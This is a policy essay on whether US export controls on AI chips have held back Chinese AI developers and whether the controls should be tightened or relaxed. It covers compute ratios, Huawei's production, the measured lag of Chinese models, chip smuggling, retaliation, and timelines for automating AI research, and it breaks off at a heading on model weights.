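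## Have chip controls held back Chinese AI developers?

Chip controls have probably held back Chinese AI developers, though by less than the gap in computing power would suggest. The US has six or seven times as much AI compute as China, and export controls are a major reason. But the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about six to eight months. Nobody knows how much shorter that lag would be without the controls, partly because Chinese developers have obtained many restricted chips anyway, by buying smuggled ones or renting them abroad.

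### The gap in computing power

In its December 2026 note, Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It appears to put the current ratio at about 6 to 1. In 2027 the ratio would reach 7 to 1 if Washington took a more transactional approach to China, or 12 to 1 if it strictly enforced the controls and stopped licensing H200s. If the American total were the same in both cases, the stricter policy would leave Chinese firms with about two fifths less compute that year than the transactional approach.

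Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar ratio by a different method. It uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022, and finds 72% of the compute in the US and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The estimate assigns chips by location, so chips in Malaysia that a Beijing company rents do not count as Chinese. Epoch's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips sold to companies based in China. It also leaves out rented compute, and it does not include smuggled chips.

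A much larger ratio, about 26 to 1, comes from comparing what Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce in 2026. Epoch AI multiplies each company's number of chips by their average power, measured in H100s:

- Huawei: 1.5 million chips × 0.59 ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents
- Nvidia: 5.9 million chips × 3.9 ≈ 23 million H100-equivalents

The gap in installed compute is smaller because Chinese companies have bought Nvidia chips for years, and because Nvidia supplies the whole world, not just the US.

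### Chips made in China

Huawei's output in 2026 will be just under 4% of Nvidia's, according to Epoch's figures. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who favours the controls, projected the same percentage in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025, with a fall to 2% in 2027. McGuire deliberately assumed very high Huawei production for those projections, of two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. McGuire's median case was under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. In both cases Huawei's output doubles but falls as a percentage of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's grows faster.

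Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000, the number McGuire had used as an extreme assumption.

But Huawei did not make those chips with Chinese parts alone. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, illicitly made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire. AI chips also need fast memory, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build in stacks and place beside the processor. The US restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates where Huawei will get the memory for this year's chips:

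| Type of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese firms can make in volume | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |

Epoch expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile this year, so controls on memory and chipmaking equipment seem to have limited Chinese production more than Huawei's rapid growth suggests.

Huawei's output is larger relative to China's existing stock of chips than relative to Nvidia's output. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so Huawei's production this year would increase that stock by almost half. Nvidia will produce roughly as much AI compute this year as the whole world had at the start of the year.

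Chip quality matters as well as quantity. The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best chip for running models, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 but has similar memory bandwidth, so it is better suited to running automated researchers than to training them. Limited supplies of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it needs mean Huawei can make only about 320,000 this year. Nvidia's software also gets more performance out of each chip than Huawei's does.

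Chinese companies can still assemble large clusters. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of older Ascend chips, only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. It could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks if it used its chips as efficiently as a good Nvidia cluster does, or in ten weeks at half that efficiency. A company with access to such a site could train a model on the scale of most of this year's Claude models, but would find it much harder to match the thousands of experiments that American developers run beforehand.

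### How far Chinese models trail

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats models like students who sit the same exams. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then looks for the date when American models reached the Chinese model's ability. The table gives its two latest overall results, from CAISI (2026) on DeepSeek V4 and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and an October result for cyber tasks from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

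| Chinese model | Skills tested | Similar American model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Overall | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI found a similar result on its general index. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

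Developers' own figures are more flattering. DeepSeek reported that V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and developers could not have tuned their models to the tests that were unpublished. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, had a similarly mixed reception. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

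Government testers found larger differences in cyber skills. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of software exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it in about 20. However, K3 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended network once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete that attack only three months earlier.

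Percentage gaps, such as Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% after DeepSeek's September release, look much smaller, but they depend heavily on which tests they include. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in the spring, but *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.5, V4 scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on a science test that both had nearly mastered, but 44% to 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language.

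Even an eight-month lag can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI rates V4 at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where each additional 400 points means roughly ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The largest smuggling case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors have indicted several of its employees, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but it specifies only $510 million worth that arrived there, over two months in 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the case involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Court cases have concluded for much less of the smuggling in Epoch's database. One plea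 deal, for example, covers 1,776 chips.

The evidence is less direct for Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List on 23 November. Bloomberg reported that the firm had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could account for the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the firm's sites. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) found that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Commerce listed six other Southeast Asian entities on the same day, but Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had delayed action against Megaspeed for months.

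Trade records also suggest that chips were smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

To estimate the total, Epoch started with allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and lowered the estimate to account for claims that might be false and shipments that might never have arrived. This gave about 530,000 through 2025. A separate estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and how much they typically sell, gave about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

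Epoch's central estimate of the smuggled compute is about a third of all China's AI compute at the time, or roughly as much as the American developer xAI had. At that level, a 6-to-1 American advantage would have been about 9 to 1 without smuggling. At the top of Epoch's range, China would have obtained more compute by smuggling than by all other routes combined.

None of this includes rented chips. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had taken data to Malaysia to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and planned to bring the models home. The Malaysian government said it was checking the reports. Such arrangements were generally legal until this November's rule, so they reflect a gap in the policy more than a failure to enforce it.

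These routes make it hard to judge the controls by the quality of Chinese models. If a developer trains a strong model on smuggled or rented chips, its success shows that the controls failed to block its access to compute, not that compute is unimportant. Nor would a weak model prove that the controls work, since the developer might have lacked money or good researchers. Models released in 2026 are also hard to link to any one version of the rules, because companies had obtained the chips over several years, under several versions. The restriction on renting is too recent to have affected those models.

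### How much do the controls explain?

Black-market prices are the best evidence that the controls have reduced China's supply of chips. Smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that if they could order as many chips as they wanted from Nvidia. So even when the controls fail to stop a purchase, they make compute more expensive.

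The size of the reduction is harder to estimate. According to McGuire, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If China had received the same share of the world's AI compute since 2022, instead of about 10%, the American advantage would be roughly 3 to 1 rather than 7 to 1. This estimate probably exaggerates the effect, because American spending has grown so fast that Chinese buyers might have lost market share anyway.

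The gap in spending on data centers suggests that chip controls may have held back Chinese AI developers. When McGuire wrote, American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese competitors. McGuire blames the shortage of chips, but Chinese companies also have less income from AI to invest. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The two explanations overlap, since a company without enough chips has trouble serving paying customers.

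Some of the shortage is due to Beijing's import restrictions rather than American controls. After Washington lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. McGuire thinks this was a tactic to win access to better chips.

#### From fewer chips to a longer lag

A rough calculation shows how much a compute gap might matter. By the relationship used earlier, a training run with a seventh of the compute produces a model about 13 points lower on Epoch's capabilities index. This year, an 8-point gap between open and closed models has corresponded to a lag of about four months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate:

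- A 7-to-1 gap in training compute costs 13 points, or six to seven months.
- A 3-to-1 gap costs about 7 points, or three to four months.

On these assumptions, the controls would account for about three months of the lag. The estimate could easily be too high or too low. A Chinese developer can reduce the effect of the controls by putting a larger share of its compute into its final training run, or by learning from American models through distillation. But the calculation ignores that fewer chips also mean fewer experiments, which may lead to worse training methods.

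The record since 2023 doesn't settle whether chip controls have held back Chinese AI developers. If the controls were steadily setting China back, its lag should have grown as they tightened, but the latest measurements are close to the average lag of seven months. Supporters of the controls can reply that China would have caught up by now without them. This is plausible because Chinese researchers were improving their methods throughout, but no available data can test it.

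#### Shortages and efficiency

Some of the strongest statements about the effect of scarce chips come from DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors this summer that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", according to meeting minutes described in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. A purported transcript of a meeting with investors also circulated online, and Momentum Works published extracts. The source is uncertain, since Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, say only that the comments are "widely attributed" to Liang.

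An executive who is raising money has a reason to say that the company lacks only resources, but DeepSeek had made the same complaint in a technical paper in December 2025, months before it completed its first outside funding round. That round raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), which suggests that DeepSeek has more trouble getting enough good chips than raising money.

Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage with efficiency. CAISI compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This is a modest advantage, and it is based on the prices customers pay, which can differ from what it costs to run a model.

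Domestic chips are also becoming more useful. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China examines whether that claim is plausible. If it is true, Chinese companies can now train very large models without Nvidia chips, though not necessarily the best models.

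Chinese developers' efficient models are consistent with their complaints about chip shortages. A company with few chips has the most to gain from using them well, and the same methods would let it do more if it had more chips. The controls may have encouraged some of these improvements. But American developers also want to save compute, and they can copy whatever Chinese companies publish, so efficiency gains seem unlikely to have cancelled out the effect of the controls.

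### Chinese work on automated AI research

Chinese developers are openly interested in automating AI research, but they have published much less than Anthropic and OpenAI about how much of it they have automated. At a state-backed technology forum in March, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted that "self-evolution" would dominate the field in the coming year and said there was already an "actionable path" to it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*). Luo's forecast came with no measurements.

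The most detailed Chinese account is *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap that 35 researchers posted on 10 September 2026. They include people at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the roadmap's five levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4, it controls what it learns next and how it adapts once in use. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself.

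The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels, with about three quarters in the first two and only about 29 (5.9%) at Level 5. Even those 29 do not amount to full automation, because the scale measures who controls the process of improvement, not how much research the AI completes or how good it is. A system can qualify for Level 5 while people still set its objectives, protect its tests and veto releases. The roadmap treats sustained gains from one generation of models to the next as an unsolved problem.

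The number of papers is also weak evidence of who is ahead, since the 491 are a survey of the field and not a record of Chinese achievements. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" very loosely, too. The works cited in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) include papers that apply it to urban navigation, financial trading and product recommendation.

Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, science and public services, and are not aiming for human-level general AI. Companies can pursue automated research without a national plan, but so far Beijing does not seem to be organising its AI policy around getting there first.

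The measured lag gives a rough idea of how far Chinese laboratories might have automated their research. On CAISI's unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% in June, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 60%. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February and 26% by August. If Chinese developers follow the same path about six months later, they could have been near the start of that rise this summer and could be well into it by early 2027. They might also get less out of equally capable models because they have fewer chips for running agents and testing ideas.

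## Should limits on chips be tightened or relaxed?

Tighter chip limits would probably leave Chinese companies with less computing power in 2030 than freer trade would, even if the limits also pushed China to build its own chips sooner. But China could withhold minerals that other countries need, data centers in countries such as Malaysia would lose business, and the risk of conflict might rise. Whether a wider gap in computing power is worth these harms depends largely on when AI research becomes fully automated.

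### What each side wants and stands to gain

Both sides accept some limits. Huang (2026) argued in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, that the US is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He added that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The practical dispute is therefore about older chips such as the H200, renting chips, and how strictly to enforce the rules.

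Amodei wants much tighter limits. At Davos in January, he compared exporting advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a version of this comparison to Huang in April, Huang called it "lunacy". Patel's own comparison, to enriched uranium, is fairer because uranium also has peaceful uses.

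Nvidia would profit from looser rules. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). He values China's AI market at $50 billion (ABC News, 2026, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*). The US government also has a financial interest, because Trump's terms for H200 sales to China give it a quarter of the revenue.

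Tighter rules would benefit Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang calls Amodei's proposals "groundless" and "hostile". Huang complained to Patel that the controls make the chip layer of the industry lose a whole market to benefit the model layer. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor. If so, Chinese competitors were little threat to Anthropic at the time, though it may want tighter rules to keep it that way.

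The argument has also become personal. Huang resigned in November over a relationship with a former executive of the Singapore firm Megaspeed, and returned 11 days later. Rhodium Group reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, linked the episode to Huang's support for open-source AI and described the ouster as a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. This accusation about motives has no bearing on how many chips China should get. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, makes much the same case as Amodei but has no AI models to sell.

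### Two scenarios to 2030

Rhodium has estimated where each policy would lead. In its first scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and channels Chinese renting of American compute through the largest US cloud companies. In its second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on smuggling and renting, and end the H200 licences. Rhodium's figures for 2030 depend on whether China succeeds in expanding its own chip production:

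| American advantage in compute | Transactional approach | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 2030, if Chinese production expands weakly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| 2030, if Chinese production expands strongly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

For any given level of Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the US further ahead. Opponents of tightening therefore have to show that it would speed up Chinese production. Even if trade kept that production weak and strict enforcement made it strong, the US advantage in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy, and strict enforcement would still have produced the larger gap in 2027.

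Converting the ratios to percentages makes the reason clearer. Assuming the same American total in every case, Chinese firms would have 20% as much compute as the US in 2030 under the transactional approach, or 33% if China successfully expanded its own production. Under strict enforcement, they would have 6% or 20%. Access to American compute therefore adds 13 or 14 percentage points, and so does a successful expansion. Tightening removes that access, so China would be no worse off in 2030 only if tightening caused nearly all of the expansion.

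A smaller effect would not be enough. If the chance of a strong expansion were 30% with trade and 70% with strict enforcement, Chinese firms could still expect more with trade, at about 24% of the American total compared with 16% with strict enforcement.

These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and ending them in 2030 favours tightening. A Chinese chip industry that developed under export limits would keep growing after that, and might eventually supply more compute than China would have had through trade.

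### Would denial speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Huang thinks export controls have already pushed China to develop its own chips. In the interview with Patel, he called an AI chip something "that they can make themselves", and pointed to Huawei's record year and a series of stock-market listings by Chinese chip companies. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that reached a similar conclusion. Analysts cited in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) expect tighter controls to partly limit access to advanced compute, while demand for affordable AI services could speed up the move to domestic chips.

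Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told the Senate that China became dominant or self-sufficient in high-speed rail, solar power, batteries, electric vehicles and drones without comparable American controls. Feith argued that China would therefore pursue self-reliance in chips whatever the United States did. "Reducing controls would not prevent Chinese indigenization – it would subsidize it," Feith said. The examples show that China doesn't need a ban to start replacing foreign suppliers. They also show that it is good at replacing them, which is a reason to doubt that Chinese chip production will stay weak.

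Huawei is currently short of advanced memory, and Chinese buyers already pay well above the manufacturer's price for smuggled Nvidia chips. Tighter limits would increase demand for Huawei's chips, but that does little for a company that can already sell everything it makes. Over several years, though, the extra demand would attract investment and engineers, so the objection that tightening helps Huawei gets stronger with time.

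Huang also argues that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because it has abundant electricity and some empty data centers that are already connected to power. This spare capacity would help only if China could make enough chips to use it. As Patel replied, a country with so much spare power gets more compute from every chip it can buy.

Chips and the machines that make them need separate decisions. Feith thinks controls on the machines may matter most. Selling China chips but withholding the machines would reduce both demand for Huawei's products and Huawei's ability to supply them. Current policy restricts chips, yet according to Feith, China still buys enormous volumes of chipmaking equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers.

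### Dependence as leverage

Huang's argument about software is better than his argument about production. He says half the world's AI developers are in China, and that if they write for Nvidia's chips, the open models they release will run best on American hardware wherever people use them. He says it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if a DeepSeek model came out on Huawei's chips first.

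Patel objected that Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, and that selling Teslas and iPhones in China did not stop Chinese companies from overtaking them. Huang answered that drivers can easily change cars, but moving developers to another kind of chip takes enormous time and energy.

If Huang is right that switching from Nvidia takes a lot of time and energy, denying Chinese developers its chips would hurt them badly at first but free them from Nvidia for good once they had switched. If Patel is right, switching is easy and dependence gives the US little leverage. Either way, the case for keeping China dependent is weak over the next two or three years, but if switching is hard, it is much stronger over the next ten or 15.

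China will also depend on US chips only if it is willing to buy them. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 as soon as Washington allowed them, and Feith says China had received no H200s as of April 2026. Feith suggests that some officials want to force developers to use Huawei's chips, while others may be waiting for a better offer. The US has also been an unreliable supplier, since it blocked the H20 and allowed it again within a few months. Nvidia announced in November 2026, during Huang's absence, that it was "no longer shipping" H200s to China.

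Renting chips offers more leverage than selling them, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at once, but nobody can recall a chip from a data center in Beijing. This is the main attraction of Rhodium's transactional scenario, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

### Military use

Nobody in this dispute openly favours equipping the Chinese military. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the hearing that she had never met an American who did (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Amodei wrote in 2025 that the aim was to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should benefit from AI in science and medicine.

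The Cairo Review argues that the military justification for the limits is based on a misunderstanding. It describes China's leading developers as civilian companies with little or no connection to the military, and finds no evidence that military-linked firms would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud. Feith cites a Reuters report that Supermicro's buyers included two Chinese universities close to the military, both already on the Entity List.

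A civilian company can also help an army without working for it. It can rent chips abroad, train a model on ordinary data and publish the weights, which the army can then run at home. Armies' unwillingness to upload secrets to data centers in Malaysia therefore offers little reassurance.

Chip limits are an imprecise way to keep AI from an army. An army could run a published model on a few thousand chips, and would presumably get priority for Chinese-made ones. The limits mostly affect the size of the country's whole AI effort, which matters more for automated research than for this year's drones.

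Huang told Patel that China has already passed the compute threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities. Patel answered that there is no threshold, because more compute always means a better model or more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Patel is closer to the truth about automated research, even if each extra chip helps less than the last. Huang then asked Patel to acknowledge that any extra sale benefits American industry. Patel is right that more compute adds danger and Huang is right that sales help American industry, so they disagree about how much security the US gives up for each dollar Nvidia earns.

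### Lost sales and enforcement

The Cairo Review estimates the disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, without giving a breakdown, and expects it to reduce companies' research budgets for a decade. To reach that total, the industry would have to lose something like an entire $50 billion market for several years. The loss is smaller if Nvidia can sell the same output elsewhere, and Patel pointed out that American AI developers also say they are short of compute.

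American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* also cites the cost of compliance and warns that foreign suppliers replace American ones when American rules are stricter than allies' rules. The risk of being replaced is serious for makers of chipmaking equipment, because Japanese and Dutch companies compete directly with American ones. It is smaller for makers of the best AI chips, because the closest substitutes in China come from Huawei.

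Enforcement has been harder than Amodei expected. In January 2025 he wrote that a company might hide $1 billion of trade, but that $10 billion would be hard to hide and a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. Trade on this scale is hard to hide, as he predicted, but it has happened anyway. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 from public statistics alone. One clue is the average price of servers from Malaysia and Indonesia, $350,000 to $450,000 each, which they consider far too high for ordinary machines.

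Huang conceded in the Senate, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and has software to help detect diversion. In his written statement, Huang said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership with the government.

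Much of this enforcement would be necessary even if the US relaxed its limits. Rhodium considers stopping smuggling and unregulated renting a prerequisite for either policy. A Chinese company that can get smuggled chips has less reason to rent from an American cloud company on Washington's terms. Scissors and Wong (2026) likewise argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. More legal supply might reduce demand for smuggled chips but would not eliminate it, since the newest chips would still be off limits.

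### Chinese retaliation

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) assesses who leads in each of eight layers of the AI industry. It rates the US and its partners as dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital services, and China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and leading in energy. Each side can therefore withhold something the other cannot quickly replace.

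The Cairo Review reports that by May 2025 China's retaliation included bans on critical minerals and rare earths, which are used in products from electric cars to weapons. It warned of production stoppages in the short term and the expense of rebuilding whole supply chains outside China in the long term.

The threat of Chinese retaliation alone has changed American policy. Last year the Commerce Department issued an Affiliates Rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign firm at least half owned by a listed company. According to Feith, the administration shelved it after Beijing made such a threat. Restricted companies could then keep buying through subsidiaries that Commerce had not listed by name.

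Retaliation is a stronger objection to tightening than self-reliance, because it would do harm even if the controls worked perfectly. But heeding that objection would give Beijing a veto over American policy for as long as the US has no other source of minerals. Both countries' leverage will shrink as the US and its partners open mines and refineries and China builds chip factories. A government that plans to tighten controls would do well to stockpile minerals first, though full automation of AI research might not leave it enough time.

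### Burdens on other countries

Limits on chips also hurt countries that neither make the chips nor set the rules. Since the November rule, Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean press report that Nanos and colleagues cite. They also cite reports that Dell and Supermicro cannot deliver servers that customers there have already ordered, that banks have paused data center loans, and that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

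Relaxing the limits might not spare these countries. In Rhodium's transactional scenario, Chinese customers go to American cloud companies, so an independent data center in Malaysia could lose its Chinese tenants under either policy.

Under the MATCH Act, which Feith supports, the US could if necessary use its legal authority over foreign products that rely on American technology to make Japan and the Netherlands comply with its controls. The Cairo Review says the first controls drew both countries into the US-China contest against their will. Their companies would lose sales in China for a strategy that Washington designed.

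Harithas (2025) warned that countries in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed their access to chips, might form a bloc and take a "Third Way". The US has good reason to avoid this, because, as Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues, it can match China's scale only as part of a coalition. The US would give up little compute by offering exemptions and quick licences to reliable local operators, and doing so might preserve a lot of goodwill.

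### Would denial make China more desperate?

The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level general AI, and were using chips from Taiwan that Chinese companies could not buy, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. Either government might also consider attacking the other's data centers.

If China cannot buy chips made in Taiwan, it would lose much less from the factories stopping than if it relied on them, and it might even gain relative to the US. Selling China some chips would restore part of its stake in keeping the factories running. But limited sales of older chips would restore very little of it, and a decision to start a war over Taiwan would involve much else.

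Denying a rival chips is most provocative when the country doing it says that the winner will take everything. Amodei wrote in his essay of a "commanding and long-lasting lead" for the US and its allies. A reader in Beijing who took this literally would have good reason to consider desperate measures. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, told the December hearing that there "will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". American officials could tighten the limits without describing the competition this way.

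Relaxing the limits might make China feel less cornered, but the extra compute would also make it better able to automate its research and use the results. The Cairo Review also predicted that American policy would continue to block any international agreement on AI safety. That looks too pessimistic so far, since the American and Chinese governments agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel this September with the chip controls still in place.

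### Why the date of full automation matters

ICLE thinks the dispute is mainly about timelines and predictions, and Patel's interview with Huang supports that view. Patel granted that China might eventually manufacture more chips than anyone else, but thought the next few years were critical because models would soon be capable of serious cyberattacks. Huang replied that, if so, the world's AI developers had to use American technology during those years. When Patel asked how this would prevent an attack, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way". Huang's strategy is designed for long-term commercial competition and does little about a danger that arrives in 2028.

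*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. A delay might be enough if full automation came during it, but would be much less useful if automation came ten years later. Amodei predicted in September that the measures he proposed would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period he considers decisive.

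Rhodium's gaps can give a rough idea of the effect on research. Suppose both countries fully automate, neither copies the other, and λ, the response of progress to extra research labour, is 0.8. If research labour is proportional to compute, Chinese research would run at these percentages of the American pace:

| Full automation arrives in | Transactional approach | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
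| 2027 | 21% | 14% |
| 2030, with weak Chinese production | 28% | 10% |
| 2030, with strong Chinese production | 42% | 28% |

Tightening helps most if full automation comes after the gap has had time to widen but before Chinese chip output matures. If the limits caused the strong expansion, both policies would lead to the same figure, 28%, in 2030. By the mid-2030s, the factories China built in response might give it more compute than it would have had through trade. The calculation assumes no copying, so in every case it overstates how far behind China would be.

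The other unknown is how far extra automated researchers can make up for missing chips. The two uncertainties together suggest different policies:

| | Strong compute bottleneck | Weak compute bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation by about 2030** | Tighten now, and end H200 sales as well as smuggling and unregulated renting | Keep the limits, but expect a shorter delay and put more effort into guarding methods and model weights |
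| **Automation well after 2030** | Give priority to equipment controls, and sell older chips only if sales clearly slow Chinese production | Limit chips mainly for military reasons, and give more weight to trade and allies |

A government has to choose before it knows which of these situations it is in. Stopping smuggling makes sense in all four, because limits have little effect if chips can be smuggled past them. Whether to sell H200s is the hardest decision. If full automation may come by 2030, refusing to sell is the safer choice, since Washington can approve a sale later but cannot take back a chip once it is sold. Huang would reply that a lost software ecosystem is just as hard to recover. That loss would probably do its damage more slowly, and would matter less if automated research had already changed the competition.

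Rhodium thinks the US will most likely follow a muddled path and commit to neither policy, because it fears retaliation and because technology figures keep gaining and losing influence in the White House. At the end of November, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the US would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. According to Tao, Representative Michael McCaul expects bipartisan support for chip legislation in the next Congress. Until then, Chinese developers can still get some American compute, but each reversal in US policy gives them another reason to replace it.

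## Can models and research knowledge be restricted too?

Governments can restrict models and research knowledge, but less reliably than they can restrict chips. Model weights are the most important to protect, because a rival who copied them would immediately have a complete automated researcher. Ideas are the hardest to restrict, because one researcher can explain a method to another in conversation. The US no longer has an export control written specifically for model weights, though it used a single letter to take two models off the market in June 2026.

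The table gives rough judgements about the five main things besides chips that can cross a border:

| What crosses the border | Research capacity it transfers | Compute the recipient still needs | How enforceable a restriction is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A complete automated researcher | Chips to run copies and test ideas, but none to repeat the training | Fairly good while the developer's security holds, none after publication |
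| Paid access to research agents | As much labour as the customer pays for, until the provider stops it | Little for the agents, more for large experiments | Moderate, because resellers can hide the customer |
| Outputs for distillation | Some of the model's skills | A good model of its own and chips to train it further | Fairly weak |
| Algorithmic ideas | Savings in compute, but no labour | Everything needed to train and run a model | Very weak |
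| People | One person's judgement and unpublished know-how | Everything needed to train and run a model | Moderate for what they see at work, weak for what they remember |

### Model weights

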